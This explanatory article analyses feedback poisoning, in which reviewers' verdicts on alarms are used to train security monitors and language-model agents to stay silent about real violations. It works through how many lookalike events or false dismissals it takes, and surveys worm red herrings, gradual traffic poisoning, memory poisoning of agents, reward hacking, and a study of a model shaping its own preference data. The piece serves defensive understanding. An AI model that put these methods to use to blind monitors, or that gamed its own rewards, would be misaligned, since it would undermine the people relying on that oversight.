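# Feedback poisoning: how dismissed false alarms can train a monitor to ignore real violations

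## How monitors learn from human review

Feedback poisoning is an attack on monitoring systems that learn from the people who check their work. A monitor is a learning system that watches a stream of events, such as emails, card payments, logins or code changes, and decides which ones to flag for human review. The reviewer says whether the monitor was right, and the monitor adjusts. An adversary who can influence the reviewers' answers can influence what the monitor learns, and may train it not to flag the events it exists to catch. Sometimes the adversary submits false answers, but the attack may also work when every answer is true, if the adversary chose which events were reviewed.

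Whether either version works depends on how a reviewer's answer gets back into the machine.

### One alarm, from event to update

A company might use a monitor to catch phishing emails, which trick people into giving up a password or opening malicious software. Each phishing email is a violation, meaning an event the monitor is supposed to catch. The monitor uses features such as the sender's domain, the links and the wording to compute a score, which is higher for emails that more closely resemble known phishing. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which is a report to a human that the event may be a violation. Otherwise, it does nothing, and usually nobody looks at the email again.

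A reviewer opens the alarm, inspects the email, and either confirms the alarm as correct or dismisses it as false. The system records this verdict and uses it to update how it treats later emails. Feedback poisoning exploits this update.

Commercial products also use scores and thresholds of this kind. Microsoft's security suite, Defender, groups related alerts into incidents and gives each incident a priority from 0 to 100, according to Redmondmag's *New Microsoft Machine Learning Tools* (January 2026). Analysts see incidents above 85 in red, those from 15 to 85 in orange and those below 15 in grey (Microsoft, 2026). These thresholds sort existing alarms, so a grey incident stays visible, though it may wait a long time in a busy queue.

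A monitor can err by flagging a harmless event (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a real violation (a missed violation). The counts below are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 (missed violations) | 100 |
| Harmless event | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

This is a fairly good monitor. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events. Yet its precision, the share of alarms that concern real violations, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. A reviewer working through the queue will dismiss about eleven alarms for every real violation.

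The culprit is the base rate, which is the share of all events that are violations: here one in a thousand. Write b for the base rate, t for the share of violations that the monitor catches and f for the share of harmless events that it flags. Then

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

If violations were ten times as common and the monitor equally good, precision would rise from 8% to 48%. Engineers can't choose the base rate, but they can raise the monitor's threshold. A higher threshold might reduce false alarms to 200 and the number of violations caught from 90 to 70. Precision would rise to 26%, but 20 more violations would get through. Reviewers would never give a verdict on those 20, because they only review events that the monitor flags, which makes their feedback one-sided.

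### Why designers want the learning

Real queues look much like the table. According to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, more than 90% of the emails that employees report as suspicious in most organisations turn out to be harmless, and without automation an analyst still has to open each one. Microsoft estimates that there are hundreds of these reports a week, each taking up to 30 minutes. At 300 reports and 30 minutes each, analysts would spend 150 hours a week on them, nearly four full-time jobs, with at least 135 of those hours going to harmless mail. Microsoft sells automation, so it has some reason to quote the upper end of the range, but the base-rate arithmetic also produces a queue made up mostly of false alarms.

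Automation alone recovers much of this time. Microsoft quotes a security officer at its customer St. Luke's, who credits Microsoft's phishing agent with saving nearly 200 hours a month by closing thousands of false alarms. When it extended the agent in March 2026, Microsoft (2026) said the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. Neither number separates the effect of learning from that of automation, since an agent that took no feedback could also close false alarms.

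Every organisation has facts that an outside vendor can't know, such as which address the benefits provider writes from or which folder of code never runs on a live server. A monitor that can't learn these facts will keep raising the same false alarms, and people will have to keep dismissing them. Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026) examines thousands of instructions that customers wrote to correct the company's software vulnerability scanner. It describes almost all of them as ordinary decisions that security teams kept having to make. Recording a decision once spares people from making it hundreds of times, and switching off learning to prevent feedback poisoning would lose that benefit.

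### Three routes from a verdict to later behaviour

The most traditional method is periodic retraining. The system stores each reviewed event with a label, 1 for a confirmation and 0 for a dismissal, and engineers occasionally train a new version of the monitor on all the stored events. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn features into a score, so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

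Logistic regression, one of the simplest models, makes the effect of a single dismissal easy to follow. The score is s = σ(w·x), where x lists the event's features, w lists their weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A training step on an event with label y changes the weights to

w + η(y − s)x,

where η is a small step size. For a dismissed alarm y is 0, so every feature present in the event loses weight in proportion to s. The more confident the monitor was, the bigger the correction. Take an email with three features, each of weight 1. Its score is σ(3), or about 0.95, and with η = 0.1 a dismissal takes about 0.095 off each weight. Later emails that share any of those features will now score a little lower as well, whether or not they are harmless. Confirmed alarms with the same features push the weights back up, so the outcome depends on the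 mix of verdicts in the collection.

Human verdicts can train monitors built on language models in a second way, by serving as grades for the monitors' outputs. A policy is the rule by which a model picks an output for a given input. For a language model, this is the probability of each reply it could write. A reward is a number that grades an output, and training on rewards changes the model's weights so that highly graded outputs become more probable. People can't grade millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that uses past human verdicts to predict the grade a person would give. Preference tuning is training that makes approved outputs more likely and disapproved ones less likely, with or without a separate reward model.

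Reward models commonly learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Researchers usually assume that a person prefers output A to output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. If reviewers choose "harmless" over "phishing" for nine out of ten similar emails, the fitted reward for "harmless" will be higher by about ln 9, or 2.2. Training the monitor against that reward model then makes "harmless" the more likely answer for such emails.

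The same click by a reviewer can produce either a label or a reward, so the two are easy to confuse. A label describes the event, while a reward grades the monitor's response to it and can reflect anything the reviewer liked or disliked, such as the wording of the explanation. A monitor trained on rewards therefore learns to do whatever its reviewers approve of, which usually, but not necessarily, means being accurate.

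The newest method stores a reviewer's feedback as a written rule for a language-model agent, without changing the model's weights. When a relevant event comes in, the software adds the rule to the text the model reads before it answers. The rule takes effect as soon as it is saved, with no training run. Anyone with access can read and delete it, which nobody can do with a small change spread over many weights. A rule can also have far more effect than a single label, because it can cover a whole class of events, while one dismissal among fifty thousand labels barely changes a retrained model.

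Some products do not fit neatly into one of these routes. Microsoft says the makers of another Defender agent, which raises its own alarms, use analysts' verdicts to adjust where it starts looking, which data tables it searches and which questions it asks.

### Two systems that store lessons

Microsoft released a preview of its Phishing Triage Agent in August 2025 and later renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. This language-model agent runs whenever an employee reports a suspicious email, and it examines the email's text, links and attachments. It closes reports it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies the email as malicious. It attaches a written explanation to each verdict.

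According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, an analyst who disagrees with the agent can change its classification and write a reason. This entry goes only into an audit record unless the analyst also selects an option to teach the agent with the feedback. If the analyst does, the software turns the reason into a draft lesson and shows it to the analyst, after checking that it is relevant to the email and doesn't contradict earlier feedback. The lesson enters the agent's memory only when the analyst saves it. When a similar report comes in, the agent treats the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict, not as a fixed rule that overrides everything else. Each alert can yield one piece of feedback, which an administrator can later reject.

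This is much narrower than the launch announcement suggested. cristinadagamah wrote that the agent becomes more accurate "with every interaction", but in the documented design it learns nothing from most interactions. An adversary attempting feedback poisoning therefore can't change later verdicts just by provoking a dismissal. An analyst must also decide that the dismissal holds a general lesson and write it down.

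The quality of the written feedback matters too. One of Microsoft's examples of good feedback is that any email claiming to come from a benefits provider must originate from one particular address. Its examples of bad feedback include the rule that an email is legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone, which would help attackers. If a mistaken lesson makes the agent more suspicious, the agent sends more emails to a human, who can notice the mistake, but if the lesson makes it more lenient, the agent closes reports by itself.

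Semgrep's scanner checks source code for vulnerabilities without running it. Its alarms, called findings, often reach a developer during a pull request, when colleagues review a proposed change before merging it. If the developer dismisses a finding and explains why, Semgrep's software can turn the explanation into a suggested "memory", which applies to all future scans once an administrator approves it. Security teams can also write memories directly.

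Semgrep reports that 25.6% of memories concern code that never runs in production and 21.9% describe protections that a software framework already provides. The rest include memories about data from trusted internal services (10.4%), mock and sample data (8.5%) and input that the program has already validated (8.2%). All of these are reasons to ignore a finding. Microsoft's lessons can make its agent stricter or more lenient, but customers seem to use Semgrep's memories almost entirely to make the scanner report fewer findings.

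A memory can have a wide scope. Semgrep gives the example of a memory that files in a folder named "certificates" are only for local development, so the scanner may ignore security findings there. This may be true when someone writes it, but it also covers every file added to the folder later, and it stays true only while the team keeps other kinds of files out of the folder.

The two products also differ in who reviews the alarms. Microsoft's reviewer is a security analyst judging a stranger's email, while Semgrep's is often a developer who wants to merge a change and may well have written the code that set off the alarm. Most of these developers are honest and know the code better than anyone else, but they can also have the most to gain from dismissing the alarm, which is why the administrator's approval is so important in Semgrep's design.

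In March 2026, Microsoft expanded its agent from email to identity alerts, such as signs of a stolen account, and cloud alerts. In May, the documentation still said analysts could teach it only about email and collaboration alerts. Microsoft's Defender change log lists no change to the feedback option up to June 2026, but this is weak evidence that the option stayed the same, because the log also omits the March expansion. On November 17, 2026, haripulapaka_msft (2026) announced in *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* that a "Triage Agent" could now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. It is unclear whether this is the same agent under a shorter name, and whether analysts can teach it about the newer kinds of alert. If they can, a single mistaken lesson could affect far more than how it handles reported emails.

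## How correct dismissals can teach the wrong lesson

Feedback poisoning is deliberate by definition. False-label poisoning relies on wrong verdicts. For example, an accomplice or a deceived reviewer might dismiss alarms about real violations. In truthful poisoning, every verdict is correct, and the verdicts are usually about lookalike events, which are harmless but share the features the monitor uses to recognise violations.

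It's easy to see how false verdicts do damage. True ones are more puzzling, since a monitor ought to improve when people tell it the truth. The argument that they can also do damage has four premises:

1. A monitor raises fewer alarms of a kind that reviewers often dismiss.
2. An adversary can cause harmless events that trigger alarms of that kind.
3. The monitor can't separate these events from real violations.
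4. Once the monitor is silent, nothing corrects it.

If all four premises hold, an adversary can send harmless events until the monitor stops reacting to them, and then commit the violation. But each premise fails for some monitors.

### Fifty-one true dismissals or eleven false ones

Suppose a monitor trains on rewards. A confirmed alarm earns 1, a dismissed alarm costs 0.25, and silence earns 0. In effect, the designer has decided that catching one violation is worth four wasted reviews. If a share p of alarms is real, the average reward for an alarm is

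p − 0.25(1 − p) = 1.25p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Below that precision, the monitor earns more by staying silent.

Suppose the monitor raises 100 alarms about urgent emails that link to an unfamiliar domain, and 30 of them concern real phishing. The total reward is 30 − 0.25 × 70 = 12.5, so the monitor should keep raising these alarms. Then an adversary sends 51 harmless emails of the same kind. The monitor flags them all, and reviewers correctly dismiss every alarm. Precision falls to 30/151, or 0.199, and the total reward falls to 30 − 0.25 × 121 = −0.25. The monitor would now get more reward by staying silent about such emails, although the 30 phishing emails still arrive and are as dangerous as before.

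An adversary who can corrupt the reviewers' verdicts has less work to do. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 11 of the 30 phishing emails, only 19 of the 100 alarms count as real, and the total reward is 19 − 0.25 × 81 = −1.25. Each wrong dismissal lowers the total by 1.25, five times as much as a lookalike does, because it removes a reward of 1 as well as adding the 0.25 penalty.

More generally, let N be the number of alarms, r the number that are real and p* the break-even precision. The truthful attack needs more than r/p* − N lookalikes, and the false-label attack needs more than r − p*N false dismissals. Both thresholds depend heavily on how precise the alarms were before the attack.

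| Real violations per 100 alarms | Lookalikes needed | False dismissals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 51 | 11 |
| 60 | 201 | 41 |
| 90 | 351 | 71 |

These are minimums. A total of −0.25 spread over 151 alarms is an average loss of less than 0.002 per alarm, which random variation in training could easily outweigh. With 100 lookalikes, the average loss would be about 0.06, which would train the monitor to stay silent much more reliably.

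The rewards are also too harsh for many real queues. The phishing monitor described earlier had a precision of about 8%, so these rewards would silence it even without an adversary. To keep it raising alarms, its designer would have to set the penalty for a dismissal below 0.09.

A monitor that learns by retraining can cross the same threshold. If it estimates the probability of a violation accurately and raises an alarm only above 0.20, it will not raise one at 0.199. For a monitor that uses stored lessons, a single dismissed lookalike might be enough to stop the alarms if the reviewer wrote that urgent emails from new domains are harmless.

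### From dismissals to silence

Some designers deliberately make their systems learn from dismissals. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes ANCHOR, an intrusion-investigation system that can add cases analysts dismissed to its baseline of normal behaviour, which is the update an adversary would want.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards can also push a model towards silence. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a small language model to decide whether to close a security alert or send it to an analyst. The reward for closing an alert was 1 if it was false and −1 if it was an attack, while the reward for sending it to an analyst was 0 if it was false and 0.5 if it was an attack. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to an analyst, so closing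 has the higher average reward when p is below 0.4.

After ordinary training on labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. After further training on rewards, called reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. It also closed more alerts about familiar attacks.

Canale calls the incentive explanation a hypothesis, and one result complicates it. When the training data included every type of attack, the single reinforcement-learning run reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. The labels came from a simulator, so the experiment tested the effect of a reward without involving reviewers or an adversary.

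Real analysts' verdicts can have a similar effect. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, built an agent that rewrites its own triage instructions using past verdicts from a large company's security centre. Nobody had tried to mislead the agent, but in one run, on alerts about access to stored Windows credentials, it adopted an exclusion for trusted local software. Its accuracy on 100 past alerts rose from 56% to 86%, but it now missed two of the eight real threats.

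REFINE also provides the best objection to the premise, because its software blocked those instructions from being deployed. The software accepts only instructions that catch every confirmed threat in the set of past alerts, and if it finds no such instructions, it leaves the alerts to human analysts. In the worked example, this rule would reject silence however many lookalikes arrived, because silence would miss 30 confirmed phishing emails. Even if 11 of those emails were wrongly dismissed, the rule would still reject silence because 19 would remain confirmed.

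But the rule can only protect against violations that reviewers have already confirmed. If an adversary sends the lookalikes first and the violation later, the set of confirmed violations may contain no relevant threat. The rule also doesn't guarantee performance on future alerts. In one of the four scenarios that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent caught only 81% of threats in a later period. They also assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or the labels. So the first premise holds for monitors that weigh missed violations against false alarms, a common design but not the only one.

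### Making harmless events that set off alarms

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, already lists something close to the second premise. In *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, adversaries flood an AI system with data that increases its detections. The stated aim is to make analysts waste time reviewing and correcting those detections, but if the monitor learns from the corrections, the data also ends up training it.

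Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe the full attack in a hypothetical example they call "the spam foretold". A spammer plans a campaign against a filter that periodically retrains on new mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages containing many of the campaign's words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues see timing as the main difficulty, because the filter must retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign starts. Words that strongly indicate spam would also be harder to neutralise.

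For an outsider, the bigger problem may be getting caught. Each lookalike has to trigger an alarm, so the adversary must put dozens of suspicious events in front of reviewers. Reviewers who see 51 odd emails from the same sender may well block the sender or investigate. Spreading the emails over many senders and weeks makes them less conspicuous but takes more work, and the number needed grows with the number of alarms. If there were 10,000 alarms of this kind and 3,000 were real, the adversary would need more than 5,000 lookalikes.

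Insiders can trigger false alarms more easily. A developer whose code is scanned can write harmless code that resembles a vulnerability, and has an ordinary reason to do so. An administrator with legitimate access to sensitive files can likewise trigger alarms through harmless activity that has an ordinary reason. The second premise is therefore most plausible where the adversary is already among those the monitor watches, or where the relevant alarms are rare and barely worth raising.

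### What the reviewer knows and the monitor doesn't

Truthful poisoning requires that the reviewer can tell a lookalike is harmless and the monitor can't. If the reviewer couldn't tell, the verdict wouldn't be reliably correct.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate such a gap with a sales pitch that reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and a harmless message that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same words, so a filter that only checks which words appear can't tell them apart, though a person can.

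Modern monitors read word order, but the record may still lack the information they need. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran argue that writing a more precise rule is frequently impossible because nothing in the record separates the harmless case from the hostile one.

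The exclusions can then cover far more than the harmless event that prompted them. An attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a program's file path just by choosing a suitable file name. People wrote these exclusions by hand, so the figure isn't evidence about monitors that learn from feedback, but a monitor that learned the same exclusion would have the same weakness.

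The premise fails if the monitor gains the right feature. Suppose the monitor in the worked example can also see whether the linked page asks for a password. All of the original 100 emails lead to such a page, and none of the 51 lookalikes do. The monitor can now treat the two groups separately:

| Linked page | Alarms | Real violations | Total reward for raising alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | 100 | 30 | 12.5 |
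| Doesn't ask for a password | 51 | 0 | −12.75 |

The best policy is to keep raising alarms about the first group and ignore the second. The adversary has sent 51 emails and taught the monitor to ignore only harmless ones. If the feature exposed just half of the lookalikes, the adversary could still succeed by sending 102.

The adversary could also add a password form to the harmless emails' pages. But the more closely a lookalike resembles phishing, the more likely a careful reviewer is to confirm the alarm, which would strengthen the monitor. The false-label attack avoids this problem because the 11 emails that reviewers wrongly dismissed are real phishing emails with password pages. The new feature therefore doesn't help, and precision in that group still falls to 19%.

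*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) suggests that a monitor could often find the missing feature if it looked harder. The paper compares AIDA, an alert-investigation agent, with five existing approaches that had access to the same evidence. The best of the five missed 40.4% of attacks, while AIDA missed 3.1%, so most of the missed attacks could have been distinguished from false alarms. This is a serious objection to the third premise, although the test doesn't seem to have included lookalikes designed to defeat the agent.

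Investigating alerts more thoroughly also costs money, about $0.11 per alert with AIDA. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues measured a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Investigating all of them with AIDA would cost roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day. A large company might pay that, but many companies would investigate only some alerts and leave the rest to a cheaper monitor with fewer features.

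### After the monitor falls silent

The monitor gets feedback only when it raises an alarm, so when it stays silent, it can't discover that it should have raised one. Theorists call learning under this condition apple tasting, after a toy problem recounted in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021). In the problem, a learner at a packing plant tries to spot bad apples by their appearance but learns whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner receives the true label if it predicts 1, which for a monitor means raising an alarm, and receives nothing if it predicts 0.

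Theory offers some hope for a learner that has gone wrong. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees the true answer every time, is also learnable when the learner sees the answer only after predicting 1. The learner then sometimes has to predict 1 just to find out the answer.

The monitor in the worked example doesn't do this, because it raises an alarm only when the expected net benefit is positive. The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for lookalikes. In the easiest setting, some available rule labels every event correctly. But if a lookalike and a phishing email have identical features, no rule can label both correctly, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the third premise is true.

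In practice, people usually have other ways to discover threats that the monitor ignored. Victims report stolen money, and investigators trace intrusions back to the email that started them. Reviewers can also sample what the monitor ignored, as in the REFINE design, where a single missed threat triggers a new round of learning. If reviewers in the worked example checked a random 5% of the ignored emails, they would have a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 30 phishing emails.

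However, finding one might not fix the monitor. While the lookalikes keep coming, a fair sample of the ignored emails will also be about 20% phishing. A monitor retrained on this sample with the same rewards will learn to ignore these emails again, because it isn't penalized for staying silent, even when reviewers know what it missed. The monitor will recover only if the rewards change or the lookalikes stop. The adversary may well stop sending lookalikes once the real attack is under way, so the fourth premise is too strong. The attack works if nothing corrects the monitor in time.

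### Evasion, reward hacking and drift

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems by whether the attacker influences training (causative) or only exploits a model that is already fixed (exploratory), whether the aim is to get violations through (integrity) or to disrupt normal work (availability), and whether the attack is targeted at a particular event or indiscriminate. *FRAME* (2025), a more recent framework for assessing such risks, keeps the first two distinctions and adds attacks on privacy.

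| | Gets violations through | Disrupts normal work |
|---|---|---|
| Influences training | Feedback poisoning that silences a monitor | Training a spam filter to block legitimate mail |
| Exploits a fixed model | Rewording spam until it passes | Flooding an inbox with automatic replies |

Feedback poisoning can be targeted, if the adversary has one particular email to get through, or indiscriminate, if any of many variants would do.

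The taxonomy also allows for poisoning with truthful labels. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get true labels for its training data, and they note that an attacker often can't choose the labels, for instance when people assign them carefully by hand. They also describe an attack that misleads a monitor through correct confirmations. All the violations that the monitor trains on carry an unnecessary feature, so it learns to treat the feature as essential, and later violations leave the feature out. *Paragraph*, a paper on generating signatures for computer worms, uses the term "delusive adversary" for an attacker who plants features in training data this way.

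Evasion belongs in the lower left of the table. MITRE's *Evade AI Model* defines it as crafting data that prevents a model from correctly identifying the data's contents. An evader disguises a violation without changing the monitor, while a poisoner changes the monitor so that it misses the violation even undisguised. The poisoned monitor may also miss similar violations by other people. Attackers can easily combine the two methods. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion* describes adversaries who first corrupt a security model's training, by flipping labels or biasing the selection of samples, and then present the inputs they have trained it to miss.

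Reward hacking needs no outside adversary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Skalse and colleagues formally define a reward as hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. The rewards in the worked example fit that definition once the lookalikes arrive, because the monitor increases its score by letting phishing through. Feedback poisoning can therefore exploit the same flaw as reward hacking, but with poisoning, someone has deliberately arranged the events so that the flaw matters.

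Genuine and adversarial concept drift are harder to tell apart. Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a model sees. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call it real when it changes the probability of a label given the features. The 51 lookalikes cause real drift in this sense, because they lower the probability that such an email is phishing from 0.30 to 0.199. Korycki and Krawczyk say that existing drift detectors can't distinguish genuine from adversarial drift, and they propose one meant to resist poisoned data.

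*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) gives three features of adversarial drift: only the malicious events change, the change depends on the deployed model, and the change is meant to subvert that model. Truthful poisoning has the second and third features but not the first. The harmless emails change while the phishing emails stay the same, so a defender who looked only for new kinds of phishing would miss the poisoning.

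### Hard cases

A careless reviewer who wrongly dismisses 11 phishing emails does as much damage as an accomplice who does it on purpose. The carelessness isn't feedback poisoning, because nobody intended the effect. It becomes feedback poisoning if an adversary knows that the reviewer is careless and sends events at the busiest hour to exploit this, because the adversary is then deliberately shaping the verdicts, even though the reviewer is honest.

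A genuine change in the base rate can produce the same numbers as an attack. If a company hires a new supplier that sends 51 urgent emails from an unfamiliar domain, precision falls to 0.199 and the monitor stops raising alerts. Nobody could tell the supplier from an adversary without evidence beyond the verdicts about who caused the events and why. A defence that depends on proving intent will therefore often fail, while one that prevents the monitor from ignoring confirmed violations works in both cases.

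Many lawful users do work that resembles a violation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed security practitioners for *99% False Positives* and found that most supposed false positives were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detect something with a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues found that 49% of alerts in one security centre had a business justification and only 0.01% were true attacks.

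An administrator who copies large databases every night isn't poisoning the feedback, even if the monitor learns to ignore the copying. If a thief later steals the administrator's account, the thief benefits from what the monitor learned but didn't cause it. That is a serious security failure, but it falls outside the definition of feedback poisoning. The definition would include an administrator who made unnecessary copies to prepare for a theft, although the logs for the two administrators might look identical.

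The last case has no obvious outsider. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) study a language model that influences the preference data used to train it. They first trained the model so that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. Another model, standing in for human reviewers, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

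When two answers had similar content, the judge preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But preference data records which answer is better but not why, so preference tuning rewarded the word along with the quality of the answers that contained it. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word about equally good, choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled answers no longer made the word more common.

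This has the structure of truthful poisoning, because the judgments were sound but the selection of things to judge was not. Whether it counts as feedback poisoning depends on how the link between quality and bias arose. The researchers planted it deliberately, and an adversary who did the same to a company's model would be poisoning its feedback. If the link arose by accident, there would be no adversary, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this happens in ordinary training. Their mechanism doesn't require the model to know that it is in training, so the result gives no reason to treat the model itself as the adversary.

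A monitor could develop the same problem if it happened to write clearer explanations when it called an event harmless than when it raised an alarm. Reviewers who rewarded clear explanations would then teach it to stay silent, even if no attacker were involved and every verdict in the data were correct.

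## Poisoning with truthful feedback

In 2006, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed that correct labels can mislead a learner. They demonstrated this on software that defends servers against worms, which are programs that spread by copying themselves between computers. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in network monitors and language-model agents, though few of their experiments involve anyone dismissing an alarm.

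### Red herrings for a worm detector

In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise a worm from captured copies. One version of Polygraph lists every string of bytes that all the captured copies share and blocks any traffic that contains every string on the list. A worm needs certain bytes to break into a server, but the rest of its contents can vary. Capturing more copies should therefore remove the bytes that the copies share only by chance, until only the essential ones remain.

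The attacker adds unnecessary strings, called red herrings, to the worm. Suppose every early copy contains the same 400 red herrings. Polygraph's list then includes all 400, and a copy that leaves out one gets through. Once Polygraph captures such a copy, it takes that string off the list, and the attacker leaves out another. This can go on for 400 rounds. Polygraph never receives a wrong label, because every copy it learns from really is a worm.

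Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage with a model of a million vulnerable computers. Without red herrings, the worm infected 4,990 of them before Polygraph captured the five copies it needed. With red herrings, it infected 330,000. The model favors the defender because it assumes every new list reaches every computer instantly.

A variant spares the attacker from keeping track of Polygraph's updates. Each copy of the worm includes each of n red herrings with probability p. After Polygraph has captured s copies, about np^s red herrings remain on the list, and a new copy contains all of them with probability p^(np^s). The expected share of copies that get through is therefore

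1 − p^(np^s).

With n = 400 and p = 0.995, 70% of copies still get through after Polygraph has captured 100 of them. Newsome and colleagues built this variant from a real attack on a web server, and the miss rates they measured followed the formula.

The damage depended heavily on the learner. Hamsa, a similar system that stops adding strings once its list rarely matches harmless traffic, let through only 5% of copies in the same setting. Another version of Polygraph, which scores strings by probability, resisted both attacks. It sets its threshold from harmless traffic, which red herrings inside worms don't change.

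But the probability version had its own weakness, which is closer to the problem of lookalikes. Before having a worm, an attacker can send harmless traffic containing a chosen set of strings, and Polygraph will correctly label it harmless. Each copy of the later worm carries only some of those strings. In the right proportions, harmless traffic with the full set scores higher than the worm, so Polygraph must either block the harmless traffic or miss every copy. Newsome and colleagues calculated the proportions and found that a wide range of realistic values would work.

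One remedy they recommend is to watch a server while the worm attacks it and note which bytes cause the break-in. This gives the learner the feature it was missing and removes most of the red herrings' effect.

### Poisoning by small steps

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a monitor that learns without labels. It watches traffic across a network and uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns behind most of the variation. The monitor treats those patterns as normal and flags traffic that departs from them. An attacker who plans to misuse a route can first add extra traffic to it. Traffic on that route then varies more, the monitor treats the variation as normal, and the later attack doesn't stand out.

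*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports tests on data from Abilene, a network that linked 12 sites across the United States. In the "Boiling Frog" attack, the extra traffic grew by a fixed percentage every week. At 5% or 15% a week, the monitor's misses rose significantly within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, the same rise took many weeks but was harder to notice. Extra traffic that grows by 15% a week doubles in five weeks, but at 1% it takes about 70.

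The researchers also built a replacement monitor, Antidote, to tolerate corrupted training data. When the extra traffic reached 10%, the original monitor became much worse at telling attacks from normal traffic, while Antidote became only slightly worse.

These tests show that an adversary can gradually shift what a learner treats as normal. They are less informative about dismissals, because the Boiling Frog attacker has to avoid raising alarms, whereas a lookalike has to raise one so that somebody can dismiss it. A monitor that learned from both reviewed alarms and everything it had let pass could be vulnerable to both methods.

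### Correct cases and bad rules

Language-model agents need much less material, because they can write a general rule after seeing a handful of cases. In *OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that reflect on recent cases and store a rule to consult later. The adversary, an ordinary user who couldn't edit the agent's memory, submitted ten cases that favoured an unusual method, which was correct for those cases but seldom works elsewhere. Eight showed another method failing, and two showed the unusual one succeeding.

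In one medical example, the more dangerous explanation of a patient's symptoms kept turning out to be correct. The agent concluded that it should always prioritise the condition with the worst potential consequences. When it then faced a feverish traveller whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya, it chose dengue because dengue is deadlier.

Why would an agent adopt such a poor rule? It can judge a method only by the cases in front of it. Wang and colleagues model these as a mixture, in which a share α are crafted edge cases and the remaining 1 − α are ordinary. If a method succeeds on a share E of the edge cases and a share B of the ordinary ones, its apparent success rate is

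αE + (1 − α)B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unusual method works on 95% of edge cases and 10% of ordinary ones, while the standard method works on 20% of edge cases and 90% of ordinary ones. If a quarter of the cases are crafted edge cases, the unusual method seems to work 31% of the time and the standard method 73%. If three quarters are crafted, the unusual method seems to work 74% of the time and the standard method 38%. The unusual method overtakes the standard one when the crafted share, α, reaches about 0.52, even though neither method has changed and every case is correct.

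The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, where the 51 lookalikes made up about a third of the alarms and so cut precision by about a third.

Wang and colleagues varied α, the share of crafted cases the agent saw. A low share had little effect, but the attack's success then rose faster than linearly and peaked when the agent saw only crafted cases. The nonlinear rise is unsurprising because a rule's apparent success changes smoothly with α, but an agent either adopts the rule or doesn't.

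The main tests used 350 school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required software tools. In maths and medicine, the attack succeeded on a question if it caused a wrong answer that the agent wouldn't otherwise have given. In tool use, it succeeded if it caused unnecessary steps. The agents in this table ran on GPT-4o.

| Share of test questions affected | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
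|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Cases and solutions only | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Full attack, with counterexample search | 37% | 27% | 46% |

The attack also worked on GPT-5.4, a newer model. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 29% in maths and from 93% to 69% in medicine.

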